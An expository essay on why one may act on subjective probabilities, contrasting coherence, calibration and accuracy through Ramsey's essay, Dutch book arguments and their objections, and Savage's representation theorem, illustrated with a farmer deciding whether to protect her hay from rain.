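# Coherence and Calibration as Reasons for Acting on Subjective Probabilities

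## What it means to act on a subjective probability

A subjective probability is a person's own numerical degree of belief that something is true. A doctor who is 80 percent sure of a diagnosis holds one, and so does a farmer who thinks there is a 30 percent chance of rain tomorrow. In decision theory, the study of rational choice in philosophy, economics and statistics, the standard rule for acting on these probabilities is to multiply the value of each possible outcome by its probability, add up the results for each act, and choose the act with the highest total. *Ramsey and Expected Utility Theory* (Zappia, 2026) recounts that Daniel Bernoulli proposed this rule in 1738 for games of chance. Economists long resisted extending it to cases where, unlike in a dice game, nobody can work out the odds from the setup. They accepted the extension only in the 1950s, when the statistician Leonard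 Savage showed how a person's own opinions could supply the missing probabilities.

Acting on a subjective probability needs a defence, because it is unclear why the farmer should risk her hay on a figure of 30 percent if that figure is only her opinion. According to one tradition, she may do so when her probabilities and preferences are consistent with one another. According to another, her probabilities must also match how often events happen, or lie close to the truth.

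### A decision about rain

Suppose the farmer has hay in the field. Protecting it from rain costs her *c*, an amount between 0 and 1. Leaving it unprotected costs her 1 if it rains and nothing if the day stays dry.

| | Rain | No rain |
|---|---|---|
| Protect | −*c* | −*c* |
| Leave unprotected | −1 | 0 |

The entries are utilities, numbers that measure how much she values each outcome. Her credence in rain, *p*, is her degree of belief that it will rain, expressed as a number from 0 to 1. The expected utility of an act is the average utility of its possible outcomes, weighted by their probabilities. Protecting the hay has an expected utility of −*c*, since the cost is the same in either weather. Leaving it unprotected has an expected utility of *p* × (−1) + (1 − *p*) × 0, which is −*p*. So protecting has the higher expected utility exactly when *p* is greater than *c*.

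That makes *c* her decision threshold, the probability above which protection is worth its cost. If protection costs 20 pounds, the hay is worth 100, and she minds the loss of each pound equally, then *c* is 0.2. She protects the hay if her credence is 0.3 or 0.9, but not if it is 0.1. A mistaken credence therefore costs her money in this decision only if it is on the wrong side of 0.2.

### Coherence, calibration and accuracy

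This arithmetic doesn't establish whether *p* was a sensible number. Philosophers and statisticians judge credences by several standards, which are easy to confuse.

Credences are coherent when they obey the three laws of probability. No credence is below 0. Anything certain to be true has a credence of 1. When two propositions cannot both be true, the credence that one or the other is true equals the sum of their separate credences. A farmer with a credence of 0.3 in rain and 0.6 in no rain is incoherent, because the two should add up to 1. The laws also rule out believing something more strongly than its consequences. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Epistemic Utility Arguments for Probabilism* gives the example of someone more confident that a die will land on six than that it will land on an even number.

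Probabilism is the thesis that rational credences must be coherent. This is a demanding standard, because a coherent person must be certain of every logical truth, including those too complicated for anyone to recognise. But it allows credences that fit the evidence poorly. Credences of 0.3 in rain and 0.7 in no rain are coherent, and so are 0.95 and 0.05, even for someone in a desert with little reason to expect rain.

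Calibration is a match between stated probabilities and observed frequencies. In a 1984 passage that Tang quotes in *Ramsey's Reliabilism* (2025), the philosopher Bas van Fraassen explains it with a weather forecaster. The forecaster is perfectly calibrated over a year if, for every probability he announces, it rained on that proportion of the days on which he announced it. For example, if he gave a 70 percent chance of rain on a hundred days, it must have rained on seventy of them. One day's weather cannot show whether he is calibrated. Assessing calibration also requires deciding which cases to group together, such as all days or only days in June. Philosophers call the difficulty of making this choice the problem of the reference class, and it arises wherever an argument appeals to frequencies.

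Accuracy is how close a credence is to the truth about an event, which counts as 1 if the event happens and 0 if it does not. A higher credence in rain is therefore more accurate if it rains and less accurate if it stays dry. The usual measure is the Brier score, which comes from meteorology. It is the squared difference between forecast and outcome, averaged over events, so lower is better. A forecast of 0.7 scores (1 − 0.7)² = 0.09 if it rains and (0 − 0.7)² = 0.49 if it does not. The Brier score is a strictly proper scoring rule, which means that a forecaster expects her best score only if she reports the probability she actually holds.

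Calibrated credences can be less accurate than uncalibrated ones. *Consequences of Calibration* (Williams and Pettigrew 2023) discusses an example from the philosopher James Joyce. Someone has credences in only two propositions, "it will rain" and "it will not rain", and gives each 0.5. She is certain to be perfectly calibrated, because exactly one of the two will turn out true. Her neighbour gives rain 0.6 and no rain 0.4, and it rains. The neighbour is not calibrated, but her credences were closer to the truth, with a Brier score for rain of 0.16 against 0.25 (lower is better). If it had stayed dry, she would have scored 0.36 and been less accurate. So a defence of acting on calibrated probabilities is not automatically a defence of acting on accurate ones.

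### Three claims that need separate support

To say that the farmer is justified in acting on her credence may mean any of three things:

- The coherence claim: her credences should obey the laws of probability.
- The maximisation claim: she should choose the act with the highest expected utility, using those credences.
- The success claim: if she does so, things will tend to turn out well for her.

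The coherence claim can be true even if the maximisation claim is false. Suppose a farmer has a credence of 0.15 in rain but pays 0.2 for protection because she gives extra weight to the worst case. Her credences may be flawless. Any mistake is in how she gets from them to a choice, and philosophers disagree over whether she is making one. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Normative Theories of Rational Choice* (2022) discusses four challenges to expected utility theory: risk aversion of this kind, infinite value, goods that resist comparison, and imprecise probabilities. Only the last directly concerns what credences should be like.

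The maximisation claim, however, depends on coherence. Suppose the farmer has the incoherent credences from before, 0.3 in rain and 0.6 in no rain, and protection costs 0.32. If she counts that cost once, as a sure thing, she compares −0.32 with −0.3, the expected value of leaving the hay in the open, and leaves it there. If she instead works through the table entry by entry, the expected value of protection is 0.3 × (−0.32) + 0.6 × (−0.32), or −0.288, so she should protect the hay. Which act maximises expected value therefore depends on how she does the calculation. With coherent credences, the two methods always agree.

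Neither of these claims guarantees success. Suppose that it rains on 40 percent of days like this one, that protection costs 0.2, and that the farmer loses 1 if it rains and she has no protection. Every time, her credence is 0.05 in rain and 0.95 in no rain. She is coherent and maximises expected utility, so she never buys protection. She loses 0.4 a day on average, but would have lost only 0.2 by buying it every day.

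Writers often offer an argument for one of these claims as if it supported another, partly because the best-known arguments are theorems, and claims made alongside a theorem can seem to share its authority. The Dutch book theorem proves that incoherent credences expose a person to a set of bets that she finds acceptable and that together lose money whatever happens. It does not prove that a coherent bettor wins. A representation theorem proves that someone whose preferences obey certain axioms can be described as maximising expected utility for some probabilities and utilities, but those probabilities may be as wild as the 0.05 above. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy entry *Normative Theories of Rational Choice: Expected Utility* presents such theorems and long-run arguments as the two main ways of supporting the maximisation rule. Long-run arguments do concern outcomes, but outcomes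 depend on how often it really rains, so a long-run argument for acting on an opinion has to connect the opinion with that frequency.

### Ramsey's two standards

Frank Ramsey's *Truth and Probability* can be considered the founding text of both traditions. Ramsey, a Cambridge philosopher and mathematician, wrote it in 1926, and it was published in 1931, a year after his death. He was arguing against John Maynard Keynes, who held that probability was an objective logical relation between evidence and hypothesis that a person could perceive by intuition. Ramsey perceived no such relations. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Frank Ramsey* notes that he suspected other people did not either, since they agreed so little about them.

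Ramsey replaced Keynes's relations with a person's own degrees of belief, which he measured by how the person would act, and he asked that they be consistent. What a man expects to draw from an urn, he wrote, "may within the limits of consistency be any he likes". But some expectations commit him to others, just as in formal logic he may choose his premises but must accept what follows from them. This is the coherence claim. Ramsey did not argue for the maximisation claim in the same way. He assumed, as a rough psychological truth, that people do what they think will best get them what they want, and he used that assumption to measure belief. In a 1929 note, *Probability and Partial Belief*, he replaced the psychology with a reading of probability as a consistency condition on the theory that people maximise expected utility.

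In the essay's last section, "The Logic of Truth", however, Ramsey calls consistency among our beliefs "obviously not enough". Formal logic, mathematics and the probability calculus only keep beliefs from contradicting one another, but he says we want them to be consistent "not merely with one another but also with the facts". He even doubts that consistency is always an advantage, since it may be better to be right sometimes than never.

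Ramsey says that a single opinion can be praised or blamed only for being true or false, but that a habit of forming opinions can be judged by the degree of belief it produces. The habit deserves praise when that degree is close to the proportion of cases in which it leads to a true opinion, and blame when it is far off. His example is a man who expects any yellow toadstool he sees to be unwholesome. If the man will treat all yellow toadstools alike, his degree of belief should in general equal the proportion of them that are unwholesome. A belief of degree 0.7 would therefore agree with the facts if 70% of yellow toadstools were unwholesome. Ramsey applies the same standard to expecting thunder after lightning and to trusting a certain feeling of memory. He then judges a particular opinion by the habit that produced it.

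Ramsey thought that this answer followed from what a degree of belief is. Earlier in the essay he had described belief of degree *m*/*n* as the kind that leads to the act which would be best if repeated *n* times, with the proposition true in *m* of them. For the farmer, over ten similar days with rain on three, protecting every time costs 10*c* and never protecting costs 3, so protecting is the better policy when 3/10 is greater than *c*. This is the threshold rule with a frequency in place of the credence. The result depends on Ramsey's stated assumption that losses add up from day to day, and the better policy can still turn out worse on any one day. In Tang's example, someone has a credence of 0.6 in rain that matches the frequency exactly, but gets wet after sensibly declining to buy a very expensive umbrella.

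Tang reads the passage as an early statement of calibration, and the wording supports this reading. He also corrects the Stanford entry on Ramsey, which describes the standard as fit with *known* frequencies. Ramsey writes of the toadstools that are in fact unwholesome, whether or not anyone has counted them. We can therefore use the standard to evaluate a habit from the outside, but it gives little guidance to a farmer who does not know how often it rains on days like this one. He may fall short of the standard and have no way of telling.

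Ramsey's claim is also limited to a man who treats all yellow toadstools alike. If eight in ten are unwholesome, 0.8 is the best single number to apply to all of them, but someone who could tell the wholesome ones by smell would do better. Williams and Pettigrew, in *Accuracy and Calibration*, say that the number matching the frequency is best only among assignments that treat every toadstool the same.

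In notes from 1928, Ramsey wrote that a reasonable degree of belief is roughly the proportion of cases in which a habit leads to truth, then listed other difficulties with this definition. A habit may come from an accidentally misleading experience, in which case we look to the wider habit of forming such habits. A card game may be so rare that a given hand has hardly ever come up, so there is no useful proportion of actual cases. Sometimes we mean the chance according to a theory rather than a proportion of actual cases. He concluded that there was no point in fixing a precise sense of "reasonable", but anyone who wants to justify action by calibration needs one.

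Keynes accepted the half of the essay about consistency but not the rest. He objected that calling induction a useful habit did not get to the bottom of it. Economists later adopted the same half. According to Zappia, mainstream readings of the essay have completely neglected its final part, and being rational came to mean simply being consistent. By that standard, two farmers who have watched the same sky for years can be equally rational even if one has a credence of 0.05 in rain and the other 0.4, and only the second protects her hay.

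## Betting arguments and the avoidance of sure loss

If rationality requires only consistency, something should be wrong with inconsistent credences. The best-known attempt to explain what is wrong with them is an argument about betting. Ramsey stated it in one sentence in *Truth and Probability*, and the Italian mathematician Bruno de Finetti made it central to his theory of probability in the 1930s.

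The argument first turns credences into prices. If a ticket pays one dollar if it rains and nothing otherwise, then on this approach someone with a credence of 0.2 in rain should regard 20 cents as a fair price and be equally willing to buy or sell the ticket for that amount.

Now suppose the farmer has a credence of 0.2 in rain and 0.7 in no rain. An opponent buys two tickets from her, one on rain for $0.20 and one on no rain for $0.70. Each pays $1 if it wins. She takes in $0.90. Exactly one ticket wins, so she pays out $1.

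| | Rain | No rain |
|---|---|---|
| She sells the rain ticket for 0.20 | −0.80 | +0.20 |
| She sells the no-rain ticket for 0.70 | +0.70 | −0.30 |
| Her total | −0.10 | −0.10 |

The two sales make a Dutch book, since she loses whatever happens. The opponent needs to know her credences but nothing about the weather. If her credences added up to more than 1, the opponent would sell her the tickets instead. *Dutch Books, Coherence, and Logical Consistency* (Mahtani, 2015) gives the example of Alan, who has a credence of 0.6 that all whales are mammals and 0.5 that not all are. He pays £1.10 for two tickets and gets back exactly £1.

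### The theorem and its converse

According to the Dutch book theorem, anyone whose betting prices break any law of probability can be offered a set of bets at those prices that guarantees a loss. The philosopher Alan Hájek gives a short proof in *Dutch Book Arguments*, taking the laws one at a time. A bettor with a negative price would pay someone to take a ticket that might cost her a further dollar and can never bring her anything. If her price for something certain to be true is below 1, she will sell a ticket for less than the dollar she is bound to pay out on it. If her price is above 1, she will buy that ticket for more than it can return.

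The argument for the addition law uses three bets. Let P and Q be propositions that cannot both be true, and let her prices be *p* for a ticket on P, *q* for a ticket on Q, and *r* for a ticket on "P or Q". Suppose *r* is greater than *p* + *q*. The opponent buys tickets on P and Q from her and sells her a ticket on "P or Q", which leaves her down by *r* − (*p* + *q*). She cannot recover this loss, because the payoffs always cancel. If P or Q is true, she collects a dollar on "P or Q" and pays a dollar on the true proposition, and if both are false no ticket pays anything. If *r* is less than *p* + *q*, the opponent reverses every transaction and she loses (*p* + *q*) − *r*.

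For example, she might have a credence of 0.2 that the first rain of next week will fall on Monday, 0.1 that it will fall on Tuesday, and 0.4 that it will fall on one of those two days. She pays 0.40, receives 0.30, and loses ten cents no matter when the rain comes.

The Dutch book theorem gives no reason to be coherent if coherent people are just as exposed to sure loss. Hájek points out that everyone who violates a given norm will eventually die, but this is not a reason to obey the norm, because those who obey it will die too. The argument therefore also needs the converse theorem, which John Kemeny and R. Sherman Lehman proved independently in 1955. It states that if betting prices obey the laws of probability, no Dutch book exists at those prices. For a finite number of bets, this is true because each ticket costs its expected payout when prices are coherent, so every bet and every combination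 of bets has an expected value of zero. A combination that lost money in every case would have a negative expected value.

Both theorems depend on what counts as losing "whatever happens". Mahtani describes Charlotte, who has a credence of 0.75 that London is a capital city, but a credence of only 0.8 that her credence is 0.75. She will therefore accept £0.80 for a ticket that pays £1 if her credence is 0.75. Her credence is 0.75, so she loses £0.20, and an opponent could have worked this out from her credences alone. Yet she seems to lack only perfect self-knowledge. Mahtani adapts the definition of inconsistency used in logic, so that a loss shows incoherence only if it would occur under every interpretation of the non-logical words in the bets. Alan would lose ten pence even if "whales" meant fish, but Charlotte would make money under some interpretations of "credence". On this definition,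 the arguments for the laws of probability still work, and coherence doesn't require people to know their own credences exactly.

### What coherence leaves open

In a comment on Dawid's *The Well-Calibrated Bayesian* (1982), the statistician Joseph Kadane described a forecaster who is sure that it will rain on every odd-numbered day and sure that it will not rain on any even-numbered day. The forecaster is coherent, so nobody can make a Dutch book against him. Kadane called coherence "a very mild set of constraints" and expected that such a person would soon see an event to which he had given zero probability.

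Suppose it rains on 30 percent of days, odd and even alike. On odd days this forecaster will pay a dollar for a rain ticket that returns 30 cents on average, so he loses an average of 70 cents a ticket. The incoherent farmer loses ten cents to an opponent who arranges her bets carefully. A guaranteed loss is therefore not always worse than an uncertain one. Hájek compares the certain loss of a penny with a 0.999 chance of losing a million dollars, and anyone would choose to lose the penny.

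One response is to require more than coherence. In 1955 Abner Shimony proposed a stricter standard, which also rules out sets of bets that might lose and can at best break even. Kadane's forecaster fails it, because his one-dollar ticket can never make him a profit. But he could meet it by lowering his credence in rain to 0.99 on odd days and raising it to 0.01 on even days, and he would still lose 69 cents on the average odd-day ticket. Hájek also doubts that failing Shimony's test reveals any inconsistency. Even an omniscient God would fail it, and a person who is certain of something can accept that a loss is logically possible while maintaining that it will not happen.

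To profit from Kadane's forecaster, an opponent has to know something about the weather, perhaps by learning from the forecaster's record. The Dutch book argument deliberately excludes that knowledge because it is meant to find faults that can be detected from the credences alone. It therefore cannot distinguish a forecaster who has studied the weather from one who has looked only at the date, if both are coherent.

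### Betting at one's credences

The theorem is about prices, and the farmer loses only because her prices match her credences. If she believed 0.2 and 0.7 but quoted 0.25 and 0.75, she would avoid the sure loss. She could also protect herself by asking more for a ticket than she would pay for it. Hájek describes the limiting case, in which someone who never pays anything for a one-dollar ticket and never sells one for less than a dollar is immune to every Dutch book.

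To reach a conclusion about credences, the argument therefore needs the premise that people bet at their credences, or ought to. This premise is close to the maximisation claim. When the philosopher Wolfgang Schwarz sets out when an agent would accept a Dutch book, he has to stipulate that she always chooses an option with maximal expected utility. Even that is not quite enough, because the offer of a bet can change her credence in the proposition she is betting on, such as that she will buy no bets today.

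The Dutch book argument cannot justify acting on credences, because it assumes that a person already does so and identifies the credences that would expose her to a sure loss. A sceptic who sees no reason to risk money on a mere opinion can accept both theorems and still refuse to bet. In a post on the Alignment Forum, a website for AI alignment research, EJT makes the related point that Dutch book arguments place no constraints on an agent's preferences, so they cannot show that she must be an expected utility maximiser.

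The premise also presupposes part of what the argument should prove. As in the decision about the hay, incoherent credences make the value of an act depend on how the farmer calculates it. If she counts the 0.20 she receives for the rain ticket once, the sale is worth 0.20 − 0.20 = 0 and appears fair. If she instead weights her net gain or loss in each kind of weather by her credence in that weather, the sale is worth 0.2 × (−0.80) + 0.7 × 0.20 = −0.02. The sale of the no-rain ticket is worth −0.07 by the same method, so she should refuse both. If she keeps to this method, no opponent can make a Dutch book against her with bets on rain. Bets that are each worth zero or more cannot add up to a loss in both kinds of weather, because such a loss would have a negative value.

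The betting premise therefore assumes that her credences in a proposition and its negation add up to 1. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Dutch Book Arguments* credits Brian Hedden with drawing attention to this assumption in 2013, and concludes that the premise presupposes a significant part of probabilism. A defender could reply that the entry-by-entry method is itself absurd, since by using it she values a guaranteed 20 cents at only 18. That may be right, but it is an objection to how she values things, and she has not lost any money.

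### Refused bets and sure gains

The farmer can avoid the loss more simply by refusing to bet, and most people never meet an opponent cunning enough to inflict it. Hájek compares the threat to the possibility of a painful death in Venice. Someone who stays away from Venice certainly avoids that death, but whether to go should depend on how likely the death is and what else Venice has to offer.

Frank Jackson and Robert Pargetter replied in 1976 by imagining that betting is compulsory. The agent must post her prices, and her opponent then chooses the size of the bets and who takes which side. Incoherent prices are plainly a bad idea if the opponent is out to win. But the prudent prices to post may differ from the reasonable credences to have. Suppose she must post a price on a mathematical statement that she cannot evaluate. The statement is either provable or refutable, so she is certain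 to lose at a price of 0.5 if her opponent knows which, while a price of 0 or 1 gives her some chance of avoiding a loss. Yet a credence of 0.5 may fit her evidence much better than certainty would.

Another objection is that every bet has two sides. If the opponent sells the farmer both tickets instead of buying them, she pays 0.90 and collects 1. Hájek calls a set of bets that guarantees a gain a Czech book. If the only bets that count are those at a person's own fair prices, sure gains are available to all incoherent people and nobody else. There then seems to be an equally good argument for being incoherent.

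Hájek repairs the argument by assuming that people accept favourable bets as well as fair ones. Suppose the farmer's neighbour has coherent credences of 0.25 in rain and 0.75 in no rain. She will buy the rain ticket for 0.20 and the no-rain ticket for 0.70, because she thinks each is worth five cents more than it costs. She too pays 0.90 and collects 1. So a coherent person can also make a sure gain, but only an incoherent person can make a sure loss, because bets that are each fair or favourable by coherent credences can never together guarantee a loss.

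This repair works against the mirror-image argument, but it gives the farmer no financial reason to change if everyone she deals with happens to offer her the winning side.

### The loss as a sign of inconsistency

Many defenders of the argument have concluded that the sure loss only illustrates what is wrong with incoherence. Just before mentioning the cunning bettor, Ramsey complains that an incoherent man's choice "would depend on the precise form in which the options were offered him". The philosophers Brian Skyrms and Brad Armendt take this to be the real fault. A rain ticket and a no-rain ticket together are worth exactly a dollar, but the farmer values the pair at only $0.90. Armendt calls this "divided-mind inconsistency", which means giving the same thing two different evaluations when those evaluations guide choice. Refusing to bet does not remove the inconsistency, since the farmer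 still has both valuations. Nor does a Czech book excuse her, because the sure gain comes from the same pair of valuations as the sure loss.

This argument is better than the one about exploitation, but it doesn't cover every case of incoherence. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy mentions a person who is less than certain of Fermat's Last Theorem, perhaps because she hasn't heard that it was proved. She violates the rule that necessary truths have a probability of 1, yet she need not have evaluated anything twice. Hájek observes that even when there are two descriptions of one thing, a person may not notice that they are equivalent. All humans have such limits on their logical abilities.

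Since everyone is incoherent somewhere, it matters whether being less incoherent is any better. Konek, in *Degrees of incoherence, Dutch bookability & guidance value*, discusses Julia Staffel's proof that there is always a way to make incoherent credences more coherent that also makes them more accurate and less open to Dutch books. If the farmer raises her credences from 0.2 and 0.7 to 0.22 and 0.72, her loss falls from ten cents to six. Accuracy is relevant because de Finetti arrived at the same concept of coherence through a quadratic score, as Schervish, Seidenfeld and Kadane note in *Proper Scoring Rules, Dominated Forecasts, and Coherence*. Under that score, some coherent pair of credences does better than 0.2 and 0.7 whatever the weather.

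David Christensen doubts that the fault lies in a person's valuations. Someone who is more confident in P than in "P or Q" has made an intellectual mistake, and it seems odd to call this a defect in her preferences. *Preference-Based Arguments for Probabilism* objects that arguments of this kind rest on questionable claims about how beliefs are connected to preferences. Christensen begins instead with "simple agents", who value only money and value every dollar equally. If a simple agent's credences are incoherent, they sanction as fair a set of bets that is certain to lose. He argues that those credences are therefore defective, and that they would be defective in anyone else who held them.

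The last step is doubtful because, as the Stanford entry argues, the sure loss comes from the simple agent's credences together with her preferences, and the same credences might do no harm to someone with different preferences. The inconsistency argument is more defensible as a claim about people who use their credences to value their options. It gives those people a reason to be coherent, but it gives no such reason to someone whose credences play no part in her choices, and it doesn't show that they should play one.

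### The package principle

The farmer's Dutch book argument assumes that because she finds each sale acceptable, she must also find the two together acceptable. This relies on the package principle, that the value of a set of bets is the sum of their separate values. Frederic Schick disputed the principle in 1986, as did Patrick Maher in 1993.

The Stanford entry gives a simple counterexample. A man has four dollars and needs two for the bus. He might risk two dollars on either of two bets for the chance to win enough to buy a newspaper, but he would be foolish to take both and perhaps have to walk home. Bets can also interfere with each other for reasons other than running out of money. Hájek imagines being confident that Labour will win and that his wife is in a good mood. She hates his betting on politics, so betting on Labour makes the bet on her mood a worse one.

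The principle is even harder to defend for infinite collections. Frank Arntzenius, Adam Elga and John Hawthorne describe Eve in front of an apple that Satan has cut into infinitely many pieces. She may eat any finite number without penalty, but if she eats infinitely many she must leave the Garden. Eating any given piece is better than leaving it, whatever she decides about the others, but eating them all is a disaster.

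The proof of the addition law needs the principle because it combines several bets, whereas the proofs of the other two laws need only one bet each. The charge of inconsistency also depends on the principle. If the farmer rejects it, she can say that she values the tickets at $0.20 and $0.70 separately but at a dollar as a pair. She then values the dollar the same way however she receives it, so she is not inconsistent.

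De Finetti's answer was to keep the stakes so small that no combination of bets could lose a person money she needed. Ramsey had already seen the drawback that people have a "reluctance to bother with trifles". Considering only bets that don't interfere with one another doesn't help either. Hájek points out that a person might be incoherent only about propositions where the bets do interfere, in which case there would be no permitted Dutch book against her and the theorem would be false.

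A more thorough answer is to state the stakes in utility instead of money. The value of the bus ride would then be part of the stakes, and losing two units would be twice as bad as losing one. But this requires a way of measuring utility, and the usual way is through a representation theorem, which also supplies probabilities that obey the laws. Hájek notes that if the theorem's axioms are acceptable, the defender of coherence already has his conclusion without the betting argument.

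## Preference arguments from Ramsey and Savage

The betting argument assumes that people bet at their credences and, in its simplest form, that they value each additional dollar equally. Ramsey's main argument in *Truth and Probability* needs neither assumption. It starts from a person's preferences and derives both her credences and her utilities from them. Because any single choice depends on both, Ramsey needed a pattern of choices to separate them. If the farmer pays to protect her hay, for example, she may be fairly confident of rain, or she may think rain unlikely but dread losing the hay.

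### Ramsey's construction

Ramsey began with a proposition that the person doesn't care about for its own sake. He called a proposition ethically neutral if two possible worlds that differ only in whether it is true are always equally valuable to her. For the farmer, "this coin will land heads" is usually ethically neutral. "It will rain" may not be, because she might enjoy sunshine whatever happens to the hay.

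Next, he needed to establish that she believes this proposition to degree one half, without asking her for a number. Suppose she can choose between a gamble that saves her hay on heads and loses it on tails, and one that does the reverse. If she is indifferent between them, her credence in heads must be 0.5. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Notes to Frank Ramsey* derive this. Let *x* be her credence in heads, and let *S* and *L* be her utilities for saving and losing the hay. Indifference means that *xS* + (1 − *x*)*L* = *xL* + (1 − *x*)*S*, which simplifies to (2*x* − 1)(*S* − *L*) = 0. She prefers saving the hay, so *S* − *L* is not zero, and *x* must be one half.

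We can now use the coin to measure her utilities. Let losing all the hay be worth 0 and saving all of it be worth 1. If she is indifferent between saving half the crop for certain and tossing the coin for all or nothing, saving half is worth 0.5 to her. Tosses between outcomes already on the scale then identify the outcomes worth 0.25 and 0.75, and so on. More generally, if she is indifferent between "A if heads, D if tails" and "B if heads, C if tails", the difference in utility between A and B equals the difference between C and D. The zero and the unit are arbitrary, as they are for temperature in Celsius or Fahrenheit.

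Measuring her credence in rain takes one more comparison. Leaving the hay in the field is a gamble that saves all of it if the day is dry and loses all of it if it rains. Suppose she would exchange this gamble for a guaranteed outcome worth 0.7 on her scale, but for nothing less. Her credence in a dry day is then 0.7. In general, if she is indifferent between getting A for certain and "B if *p* is true, C if it is false", her credence in *p* is (*u*(A) − *u*(C)) / (*u*(B) − *u*(C)), where *u* is her utility for each outcome. Ramsey defined conditional credences in a similar way, and derived the laws of probability from these definitions and axioms about preference.

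Ramsey had built part of that result into his definitions. The Stanford notes point out that the formula presupposes that credences in a proposition and its negation add up to 1, as the betting premise did. He also had to assume, without proving it from his axioms, that the formula yields the same credence whichever outcomes serve as prizes. *Ramsey's Representation Theorem* attributes some of the confusion about the construction to decision theorists' failure to separate measuring degrees of belief from justifying claims about rational belief. A method of measurement that assumes credences add up to 1 can't also prove that they should, just as a thermometer built on the assumption that mercury expands evenly can't be used to prove that it does.

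Philosophers have also questioned whether any proposition is ethically neutral, since almost anything might matter to someone. In *Ramsey without Ethical Neutrality*, Elliott avoids the problem by proving a new Ramsey-style theorem that doesn't use the notion.

### Savage's axioms and theorem

Savage's *The Foundations of Statistics* (1954, revised 1972) derives probabilities from preferences without starting from a proposition believed to degree one half. It describes every decision in terms of states, consequences and acts. A state is a description of the world that leaves out nothing relevant. A consequence is anything that may happen to the person, and an act assigns a consequence to each state.

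In Savage's example, a man is finishing an omelette. Five good eggs are already in the bowl, and a sixth may be rotten. If he breaks it into the bowl, he gets a six-egg omelette or none. If he breaks it into a saucer first, he has a saucer to wash but cannot spoil the other five. If he throws it away, he gets a five-egg omelette and may have wasted a good egg. The farmer's table has the same form, with the weather as the state.

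Savage then lays down seven postulates about preferences between acts. The first is that the person can rank all acts. For any two, she prefers one or is indifferent between them, and if she prefers one act to a second and the second to a third, she also prefers the first to the third.

Savage's second postulate expresses what he calls the sure-thing principle. In his example, a businessman is considering buying a property and thinks the outcome of the next presidential election affects its value. He finds that he would buy if he knew the Republican would win, and also if he knew the Democrat would, so he buys. In the formal version, two acts have the same consequences if some event does not occur. A person's preference between them should then depend only on their consequences if the event does occur, so changing the shared consequences in the same way for both acts should not change her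 preference.

The third postulate is that learning that an event has occurred does not change how she ranks consequences. Someone who would rather have a bathing suit than a tennis racket for a picnic, until she learns that there will be no water nearby, seems to violate this. Savage replies that buying the bathing suit is an act, and that the consequences are things like a refreshing swim, or sitting on a beach with a new racket while one's friends swim.

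The fourth postulate makes it possible to compare probabilities by offering prizes. Suppose a person has a brown egg and a white one, and will win a dollar if the one she picks is good. She will get two good eggs in exchange for hers either way, so she has no other reason to care which is rotten. If she picks the brown egg, she considers it more probable that the brown egg is good. Under the postulate, she would make the same choice for any other prize, even a penny. The fifth postulate requires only that she prefer some consequence to another, so that there is a prize worth winning.

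From these five postulates, Savage derives a ranking of events from less to more probable, but not numerical probabilities. Those require a sixth postulate. If an agent prefers one act to another, she must be able to divide the states into events so improbable that changing either act's consequences in any one of them, however drastically, would not reverse her preference. Savage suggests that long sequences of coin tosses provide such events. A seventh postulate covers acts with infinitely many possible consequences.

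The proof measures an event's probability by dividing the states into many almost equally probable parts and counting how many of them together are about as probable as the event. Suppose the farmer thinks the 1,024 possible sequences of ten coin tosses are equally probable. She would rather stake a prize on rain than on a set of 307 sequences, but would prefer a set of 308 to rain. Her probability of rain is then between 307/1,024 and 308/1,024, or about 0.3, and more tosses would narrow the range.

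With the probabilities in place, Savage constructs a utility function by a method he takes from John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern. He then proves that if a person's preferences satisfy the postulates, exactly one probability function can be combined with a utility function so that she prefers one act to another if and only if the first has higher expected utility. Her utilities are unique except for the choice of zero and unit. If *U* describes her preferences, so does *aU* + *b* for any positive number *a* and any number *b*.

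### Consistency without a test against the world

This theorem supports the maximisation claim, which the Dutch book theorem does not. If a person's preferences do not maximise expected utility for any probabilities and utilities, they violate at least one postulate. If she accepts the postulates as standards for her preferences, she has a reason to revise those preferences. Savage used the postulates to check his own decisions for consistency and to make complicated decisions depend on simpler ones. A farmer who can't decide whether to insure a whole season's hay could work out her probabilities and utilities from easier choices about coins and single days, then use them to calculate whether insuring has the higher expected utility.

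She can do all this without looking at the sky. The postulates concern how her preferences relate to one another and don't depend on which state is true, so no weather record could show that her preferences violate them.

Suppose two farmers each have to decide whether to protect their hay on each of 100 days. Protection costs 0.3 a day, and a farmer loses 1 each day it rains on unprotected hay. The first farmer assigns rain a probability of 0.9 every day, and the second assigns it 0.1. Both rank all acts by expected utility, so both satisfy every postulate. The first protects her hay every day and loses 30. The second never protects hers and loses 20, because it rains on 20 days. If it had rained on 40 days, the second would have lost 40 and the first still 30.

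Savage calls his theory "a code of consistency for the person applying it", as opposed to a system of predictions about the world, and he allows that two reasonable people with the same evidence may have different degrees of confidence in the same proposition. He compares the theory to logic, which can be used to show that a person's beliefs contradict one another, but not which of them she should give up. For example, a person might think that all 32 sequences of five coin tosses are equally probable, but also that four or five heads are more probable than heads on the first two tosses. If the sequences are equally probable, these events have probabilities of 6/32 and 8/32, so she has made a mistake somewhere. She will probably correct the second opinion, but the theory doesn't require her to. Savage lists this lack of guidance among the theory's shortcomings.

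### When opinions converge

But evidence can bring consistent people's probabilities closer together. Suppose two farmers agree that it rains on either 20 percent or 60 percent of days, independently from day to day. The first gives the 60 percent rate a probability of 0.9, and the second gives it 0.1. Their probabilities of rain tomorrow are then 0.56 and 0.24. If protection costs 0.3, only the first will buy it.

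It rains on two of the next ten days. This record is about 28 times as probable if the drier hypothesis is true as if it is false. By Bayes' rule, the formula for revising probabilities on new evidence, each farmer should multiply her odds on the drier hypothesis by that ratio. The first farmer's odds rise from 1:9 to about 3:1, and the second's from 9:1 to 256:1. Their probabilities of rain are now 0.296 and 0.202, so both leave the hay out.

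Savage proves a general version of this result. Each observation multiplies the odds by a ratio, so a series of observations adds independent terms to the logarithm of the odds. If the hypotheses predict different things, the average term favours the true one. By the law of large numbers, the odds on the true hypothesis are then almost certain to grow beyond any limit. A person who gives every hypothesis some probability can therefore be almost sure in advance that enough observations will leave her nearly certain of the true one. Two people who start with different probabilities will also end up with similar ones.

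The result does not help the farmer who stayed at 0.9 through 80 dry days. Her forecasts are consistent with one another if she regards the days as independent and is certain from the start that the chance of rain on each is 0.9. Savage points out that a hypothesis with a probability of zero stays at zero whatever the evidence. He also shows that, for someone who thinks the order of wet and dry days is irrelevant, past days make no difference to her predictions only if she was certain of a single frequency to begin with.

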